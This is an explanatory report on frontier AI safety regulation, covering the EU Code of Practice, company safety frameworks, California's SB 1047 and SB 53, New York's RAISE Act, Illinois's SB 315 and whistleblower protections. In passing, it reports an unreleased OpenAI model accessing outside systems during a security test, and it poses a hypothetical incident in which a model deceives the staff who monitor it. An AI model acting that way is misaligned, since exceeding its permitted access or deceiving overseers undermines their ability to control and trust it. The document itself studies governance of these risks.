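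Other requirements go beyond what companies promised in Seoul. Every signatory must assess the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers. It must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached, and leave a safety margin in its judgements in case tests understate a model's abilities or users get around the safeguards. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must review whether it has followed its own framework and record any failures.

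The code also kept the stopping condition from companies' frameworks. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withdraw it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The drafters required companies to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. A company must give its framework final approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, then send the AI Office the full, unredacted version within five business days. Because the notice is due within two weeks of the company crossing the compute threshold, or learning that it will, the company has at most six weeks from that point to approve the framework. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

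#### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

The hardest argument was over who should test the models. The first draft, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office. Companies objected that this went further than the AI Act, which lets providers do their own evaluations. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS.

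The final text keeps the requirement but no longer names the AI Office as a tester, and it exempts providers in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of a flagship could qualify, but a new flagship that scores higher than the old one normally could not. The reference can be a model that has been through the Code's full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared, if the provider knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

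The other exception is for a provider that searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible because there are few qualified evaluators. But the company runs the search and decides who is qualified, so the value of the exception depends on whether the AI Office looks closely at failed searches.

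#### Who signed, and why a voluntary code matters

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, although it has its own safety framework. Most of the smaller signatories have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

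The Commission and the AI Board, where national governments are represented, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. But the Code states in its objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The legally binding requirements come from Article 55 of the Act, which applies to both Meta and OpenAI.

The Code grew out of companies' safety frameworks and now shapes how such frameworks are written. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers released in August, draws mainly on the Code and only secondarily on the companies' policies. Two years earlier, METR was proposing such frameworks to companies when no law required them.

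### Anthropic's text for legislators

Anthropic also wrote a proposal for lawmakers in 2025, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework. Unlike a responsible scaling policy, it is a model for rules that would bind other companies too. Anthropic suggested that a state, a national government or an international body could adopt it. The rules would require only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS included the framework in its comparison of nine schemes because it appeared while legislators were debating the main state bills.

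CSIS rates Anthropic's proposal, along with the Seoul commitments, as the lightest of the nine it compares. The proposal is also the only one without measures to protect models from theft or unauthorised access, which CSIS finds surprising. Anthropic's own policy treats the security of model weights as a central safeguard, so the company was asking legislators to require less than it already required of itself. That may be defensible as a realistic minimum for a law that has to pass, but it also suited a company that would have to comply with it. The state laws went further and included security measures.

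### What companies changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version and dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, some safeguards remain commitments whatever rivals do, mainly the third-level protections already in place, while more demanding ones, including security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also added a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals, along with reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

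Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the careful one falls behind and the danger remains. It added that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that the federal government had little interest in safety rules, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Williams and Freund report another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger huge costs, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare it.

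Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund first criticized the change, then warmed to it because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and the version that took effect on 8 July 2026 is the ninth in less than three years.

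On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet both California's statute and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's definition of severe harm repeats California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and its four risk categories are the Code's, in places word for word. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework continues separately and covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has similarly divided its documents, with a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties.

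The split matters for enforcement because OpenAI has designated the new document as the framework that California can penalise it for breaking. Its more ambitious promises are in the Preparedness Framework, which it can rewrite more freely. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI started on a new version of that framework in August 2026, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a security test. The 2023 policies had described this kind of pause, although OpenAI itself decided when to stop and would decide when to resume.

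| Step | What it added | What it dropped or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | Thresholds, safeguards and a pledge to pause | Outside enforcement |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The same promises from 16 companies, later 20, with a deadline | Penalties, and anyone to check compliance |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Four fixed risks, forecasts, outside evaluators, full access for the AI Office | Guaranteed publication; outside testing in two cases |
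| Anthropic's proposal, 2025 | A model disclosure law for the largest developers | Security measures |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Civil penalties for breaking one's own framework | A duty to withhold dangerous models |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap | The pledge to pause |
| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | One document for California and the EU | Practices beyond the law, which stay in a separate document |

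### Do companies follow their frameworks?

Most of the evidence concerns the quality of the framework documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers and found commitments so vague that an outsider often could not tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best existing practice of every competitor would score 54 per cent, compared with a median of about 18 per cent.

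Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. CSIS cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which judged every company's risk management weak or very weak and gave the best a score of 34 per cent. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. All these groups favour stronger safety rules and chose their own criteria, so their agreement matters more than the exact scores.

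Evidence of what companies do is scarcer, and much of it comes from the companies. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported four lapses, including a round of evaluations completed three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none had made its models meaningfully less safe. It also extended the deadline it had missed, from three months between evaluations to six, which a voluntary policy allows. Under California's law, missing such a deadline could expose a large developer to a penalty if the deadline appeared in its legally required framework.

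OpenAI's newer document has a different gap. The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of all four specified risks. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it was doing so for three, and that its method for the fourth, harmful manipulation, was still at an early stage. It argued that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, but the Code's text still requires the estimate.

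Companies have also shown restraint that their frameworks didn't require. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a limited number of vetted organisations because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. This was consistent with the Seoul promise to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. But Anthropic had removed the references to cyber operations from its own policy two months earlier, and even the old version had listed them only as a capability to keep assessing. CSIS concludes that no authority could have compelled the decision, and that another company might have decided differently.

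### Good practice made binding, or a standard that firms wrote?

Anthropic regards this history as a success. One aim of its policy was for governments to require what it had done voluntarily, and it cites California's statute, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code as cases where they have begun to do so. The events of 2026 give this view some support. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, but as a signatory of the Code it is still committed not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and leaving the Code would not release it from the EU AI Act.

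The same record supports a less flattering account, in which developers decided what the law would require of them. They choose their own thresholds in both Europe and California. The Code defines "best practice" as whatever providers of the most capable models accept as best. Companies fought mandatory outside testing and won exceptions to it in Europe, while most of the state bills that passed mirrored what the industry already did. Anthropic's draft for legislators was less demanding than its own policy.

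Laws based on company documents may also repeat their omissions. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would respond together if prevention failed. The Code partly fills that gap by requiring companies to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Mengesha wants companies to agree on a joint response in advance, which the Code does not require.

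Neither account fully fits the record. METR, rather than the developers, proposed the idea, and independent experts drafted Europe's Code. They added duties that no company had offered in Seoul, such as unredacted access for the regulator and yearly compliance reviews. But the companies kept the power to make the initial decision about how much risk is acceptable.

That power has firmer limits in Europe than in California. A signatory must justify its criteria to the AI Office, which does not have to accept the Code as proof of compliance. But the Code's wording leaves room for argument. Its test concerns risks "stemming from the model", while Anthropic's new policy lets the company report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and carry on. Anthropic could tell the AI Office that its model adds little to that risk, and the Office would have to decide whether a small addition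 to a large danger is acceptable.

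## Why did California's second bill pass, and what did other states copy from it?

California's legislature has passed two frontier AI bills, both by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 in August 2024, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. SB 53 passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate supported the stricter SB 1047 about as strongly as the milder SB 53, but SB 1047 failed because the governor vetoed it, while he signed SB 53.

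### What SB 1047 would have required

The central provision of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

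Many of the duties applied before training began. A developer needed strong protection against hackers, a written safety and security protocol, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. The definition excluded copies that outsiders ran on their own machines, but critics still attacked the duty as technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

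The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign an annual statement.

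The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing power. When a customer used enough of it to train a covered model, the company had to establish who the customer was, how they were paying and whether they intended to train such a model. It also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

The attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 per cent for later violations. For the $278 million training run of Cedar, the invented company in the compute examples above, the maximum penalties would have been about $28 million and $83 million. A court deciding whether a developer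 had been careful enough would have compared its protocol with those of rivals with similarly powerful models. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the compute threshold.

### The veto

SB 1047 split AI researchers and companies. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, supported it, as did Elon Musk, the owner of xAI. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also listed Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, among the bill's critics. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that small developers could build dangerous models too.

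In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (29 September 2024), Newsom made the same argument about small models and added two more. He objected that the bill ignored how a system would be used, such as whether it would make critical decisions or handle sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence about where its abilities were heading.

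Newsom rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in matters touching national security. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

In his veto message, Newsom did not criticise the audits, the shutdown duty or the penalties by name, yet SB 53 dropped or softened all three. It kept a threshold based on size, which had been his main complaint. He may have had other objections that he did not publish.

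### The governor's experts

When Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with Li and other researchers on a scientific analysis of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He had thus asked a critic of SB 1047 to help lay the groundwork for its replacement. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

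Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. SB 1047 had focused on whether a developer was being careful enough, but the experts started from the problem that developers know far more about the risks of their models than anyone else does. They compared this with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. Their main remedy was disclosure, which they summed up as "trust but verify". If companies have to publish how they assess and reduce risks, outsiders can check their reasoning and legislators can learn from the disclosures.

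Requiring disclosure also dealt with Newsom's complaint about evidence, since it can produce the evidence that a stricter law would need. The weakness is that there may not be time to pass the stricter law.

The experts also recommended requiring companies to report serious incidents, allowing users to report them, and protecting whistleblowers even when the danger they report breaks no law. They said developers should face independent evaluation. They cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models.

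### How SB 53 shrank

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, before the experts had finished. In July Wiener added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting, and presented them as the experts' recommendations. He ended one social media post about the new text with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

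By then he had already dropped the duties before training and on computing clusters, the ban on releasing dangerous models, and the new board. The July text replaced the release ban with a weaker rule, under which a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have to publish its reasons.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then made the bill somewhat stricter. Its July amendments added yearly outside audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that posed an imminent threat, and a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut down its model. The committee stressed that this last duty covered disclosure only, so a developer that lacked this ability could comply by saying so. It also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

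Amendments on 5 September, in the last days of the session, reversed much of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them in a second analysis, and gave the reason as "opposition concerns":

- The audit duty disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue line for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
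- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer.
- Developers would send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, instead of publishing them.

The signed act also omits the shutdown disclosure and the duty to explain a dangerous release. In the text that AGORA reproduces, none of the ten topics that a framework must cover mentions shutdown. Shutdown powers have since returned in proposals before Congress.

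The September text also narrowed the definition of an incident. The July text counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Under the signed act, such access counts only if someone dies or is injured, so a company would not have to report the theft of its best model if nobody was hurt.

The casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk, however, fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, so the law covers smaller disasters. Other parts of the definition became narrower. The July version included cyberattacks that a model merely assisted, whereas the final text covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

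SB 53's penalties are much lower than SB 1047's but apply more widely. SB 1047 reserved its percentage penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to publish a document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement or breaking its own framework, whether or not anyone was hurt. For a company with Cedar's annual revenue of $5 billion, $1 million is 0.02 per cent of revenue, so a single penalty is unlikely to deter much by itself.

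Anthropic supported SB 53 and, in its letter to the committee, contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. SB 53's sponsors also stressed how little it required. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, wrote that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025).

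The main trade groups still objected to the bill days before the final vote, though some had barely had time to read the new text. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct any violation before the state could impose a penalty. They also argued against the bill by quoting a warning from the governor's experts about thresholds based on company size.

When he signed SB 53, Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states.

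### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three and a half months earlier. That version was closer to SB 1047. Gluck notes that it prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that California had abandoned. It set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

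Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back New York's RAISE Act after lobbying by technology companies, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it in the new year. In her signing memo, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. California's text solved that problem because it lists what a framework must contain, and it was already law in another large state.

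The memo also addressed a concern that trade groups had raised in California about models that other companies modify after release. Under the deal, a developer reporting an incident with such a model may describe the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models. It also cut the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, though law firms' summaries disagree about repeat violations. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office in the Department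 of Financial Services with broader power to write further rules than any Californian agency has.

### Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The legislature modelled it largely on the California and New York acts, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported, and added an annual outside audit. At the signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

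The act's whistleblower protection and its duty to file a disclosure statement with the state start on 1 January 2027. The duties to write a framework and undergo an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Michigan's House Bill 4668 and Massachusetts' S. 2630 would also require published safety frameworks. Both were still pending in June 2026, when CSIS compared them with the others. The Massachusetts bill uses California's compute and revenue thresholds, which suggests that its drafters worked from SB 53. Michigan's bill uses a spending threshold alone because its sponsors drafted it before California settled on revenue. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before their legislatures' two-year terms end around the new year.

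| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before training | Yes | Before release | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publication | Redacted copy | Redacted copy, plus a report on each model | Redacted copy | As in California | As in California |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
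| Shutdown ability | Required | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; law enforcement also told if danger is imminent |
| Largest penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million; summaries differ on repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
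| Harm figures | Mass casualties or $500 million | Over 50 people or $1 billion | 100 people or $1 billion | As in California | As in California |
| Status, December 2026 | Dead | In force | Replaced | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027, in two stages |

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The laws are largely alike on frameworks and definitions but differ on deadlines and audits.

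### Three days or fifteen

Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's 72-hour deadline came from SB 1047, the failed California bill that inspired the RAISE Act, and that Hochul's rewrite kept it. Illinois could have copied either California's deadline or New York's, and it put New York's into law, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third‑party audits of frontier AI*.

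Suppose a company discovers at noon on Monday 1 February 2027 that its model has been deceiving the staff who monitor it, in a way that qualifies as an incident in all three states. The company must report it to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday, and to California by 16 February. If the incident threatens someone's life, California and New York require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, and Illinois also requires it to notify law enforcement.

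The trade groups argued that a company may not know all the facts even within 15 days. California partly addressed this by letting developers amend a report later, which also makes a shorter deadline more workable. Companies that operate nationally will probably work to New York's 72-hour deadline, since their New York reports will be due long before California's.

### What happened to the audit

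The audit requirement changed more from bill to bill than any other provision. SB 1047 would have given auditors access to unredacted material and required them to list each failure to comply. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the auditors' report. A state agency would have written rules for the audits, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something could have been fined.

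In July 2025 the Assembly committee added a narrower audit requirement to SB 53. Auditors would check whether a company had followed its own protocol, but not until 2030, because the committee thought the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow. The committee described the requirement as a way to implement the experts' advice on outside assessment. By September the requirement had been removed, and the committee noted in its analysis that month that it had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation.

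Under the signed act, a large developer only has to disclose how it uses outside assessors, including how far they were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so.

New York's bill also had an audit clause when its sponsors introduced it, but lawmakers removed the clause before they passed the bill in June 2025. California had not yet added its own clause, so New York cannot have copied California's later deletion.

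Illinois kept its audit requirement through a round of bargaining similar to the one that removed California's. Lawmakers amended the bill to answer concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect a company's proprietary information. They also moved the audit date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

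OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the audit requirement "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The criticism has some merit, because there is no settled method for auditing an AI developer's safety work, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company. The amendments on qualifications and content partly address this.

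A more serious limit is that auditors will measure each company against commitments it wrote itself. Reviewers of existing frameworks have found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. SB 1047 would have addressed this by requiring protocols that a third party could readily check. Without a similar rule, a company can make its audit easier to pass by promising less.

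### Lessons or lobbying?

Other states could learn from California which text a governor would sign and which duties the companies would tolerate, but they had little or no evidence of how its bills worked in practice. Political scientists have found that states abandon laws that have floundered elsewhere, but SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody could learn how it worked. New York's governor agreed to adopt SB 53's approach before that act took effect. Illinois legislators voted less than five months after it did, and California's emergency office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027.

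There is good evidence of learning in that narrower sense. Wiener dropped the most burdensome parts of SB 1047 before the summer's bargaining began, and he based the new bill on the experts' recommendations. The committee's analyses trace its transparency, incident-reporting and whistleblower clauses to particular passages in the experts' report. Hochul then took a text that another governor had already scrutinized and approved.

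The other explanation is that industry pressure removed whatever cost the companies most. The best evidence is the September cuts, which lowered the penalties, raised the revenue threshold and dropped the audit requirement. The experts had not asked for the first two changes, and they had favoured audits in principle. The committee attributed the changes to opposition, not to new evidence. In New York, the governor also asked to weaken the bill after the industry lobbied.

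Industry pressure does not explain everything in these laws, however. Trade groups failed to get a 60-day grace period or to keep an audit requirement out of Illinois's law. The two best-known frontier developers backed that requirement even though a trade group opposed it, possibly because an audit costs a company with billions in revenue relatively little and also binds its largest rivals. Liability and the release ban could have cost them much more, and neither is in any of the three state laws.

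The two explanations are hard to separate because the veto Wiener learned from had followed an industry campaign. The strongest case for pressure rests on the September amendments, but the people who made them have explained little. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held discussions with the trade group TechNet, according to the newspaper's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Wiener said two weeks later that he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked his staff who was behind individual edits, a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer these questions".

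## How did whistleblower protection enter AI safety bills, and why did New York drop it?

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. In early 2024, much of what worried staff at AI companies was legal. No American statute required a developer to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, for example, so an engineer whose employer skipped the test had no violation to report.

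The statute also leaves out contractors, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. AI companies often hire contractors to red-team and evaluate their models, so the statute doesn't protect some of the people best placed to notice and report a problem.

A legislature can close the gap by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not anyone broke the law, or by making the dangerous conduct unlawful so that ordinary whistleblower protection applies. California has done some of both.

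### The exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff stood to lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars unless they signed nondisparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. OpenAI later said it had removed those terms, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In July a group of former employees still asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate the company's nondisclosure agreements.

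Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that year. He publicly alleged that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's safety procedures required. If he was right, the release broke a company rule but did not clearly break a law.

In early June, Kokotajlo and more than a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that existing whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with independent experts, and a promise not to retaliate against staff who spoke out after internal processes had failed.

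### What the letter changed in SB 1047

The April version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), which came out before the letter, had a whistleblower clause that barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who went to the attorney general. It counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on a model's hazardous capabilities, and it required an anonymous internal channel. But the clause covered only reports of breaches of the bill's own safety duties, so it would not have covered a danger that the drafters had not foreseen.

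The Assembly's privacy committee considered the bill on 18 June. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), opens with a long quotation from the letter and records Senator Wiener's agreement to expand the whistleblower protections. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that she helped add the protections because industry insiders said they felt muzzled by nondisclosure agreements.

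A later version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* let employees tell the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". This applied even to models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The bill barred developers from using terms of employment to block such reports. Its ban on retaliation also applied to a developer's contractors and subcontractors, whose staff could use the developer's anonymous reporting channel.

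The letter therefore explains why the clause became so broad, but not why the bill had one. Companies did little to oppose the clause. In long letters to lawmakers about SB 1047, Meta, Microsoft and Google focused on testing, liability and open-source models and said little about whistleblowers. That may be why Wiener could start again with whistleblower protection in January 2025, when almost everything else in the vetoed bill was too contentious to revive.

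### What SB 53 protects

The whistleblower clause that became law is narrower than the one Newsom vetoed. Section 4 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects only "covered employees", the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. It no longer covers contractors, unpaid advisers or subcontractors' staff.

These employees can report violations of the act's transparency rules as well as dangers from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. Developers may not punish employees for reporting or write contracts that prevent it.

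LawAI points out that it is unclear how many people the definition of a covered employee includes. A court could read it to mean only the team that works on catastrophic risk. It could also include a large share of a company's staff, because anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for preventing unauthorised access to a model's weights. The whistleblower section counts such access as a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property, whereas the act's incident-reporting rules require death or bodily injury.

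The level of danger is a harder limit, because the report must concern a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. An employee who expects 49 deaths falls just below the casualty threshold, and few people could make such an estimate about a new technology with any confidence. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting. The statute requires only "reasonable cause to believe", which should protect employees who make honest mistakes, but employees deciding whether to risk their careers can't be sure how a judge will apply that standard.

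#### The internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

An employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who files a sincere but poorly supported report could therefore lose a retaliation case if the company identified and punished them. LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who wrote a report, and that this is easier when only a small group may use the channel.

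#### Going to court

An employee who sues must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. The court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether letting it continue would frighten other staff. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

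The official penalty is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for breaking the act's transparency rules and the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". A private suit for damages is the greater deterrent, but the employee must be willing to bring one.

#### How the transparency rules help other employees

SB 53 also widened protection for staff who are not covered employees by making more conduct unlawful. Section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports a large developer for breaking its own published framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. If a company's framework required approval before an early release like the one Kokotajlo described, any employee could now report the company for skipping that approval.

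SB 53 does less about the nondisparagement agreements that began the dispute. It stops a developer from using a contract to block reports to the authorities or to responsible colleagues, but it does not explicitly protect disclosure to the press or the public. An agreement that allows those reports could still bar a former employee from criticising the company in public without violating SB 53. Staff who resign with public warnings, as some did in autumn 2026, must rely on other protections.

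It is also unclear what happens after an employee makes a report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The act exempts employees' reports from public records requests, so outsiders will learn about them mainly from the attorney general's yearly summary, which begins in January 2027 and must be anonymized and aggregated. Until then, there is no official count showing whether employees use the law.

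### Why New York's clause disappeared

New York's RAISE Act also began with a whistleblower clause. In a memo accompanying the bill, its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, listed four things AI labs should do, one of which was not to fire employees who flag risks, according to MultiState.

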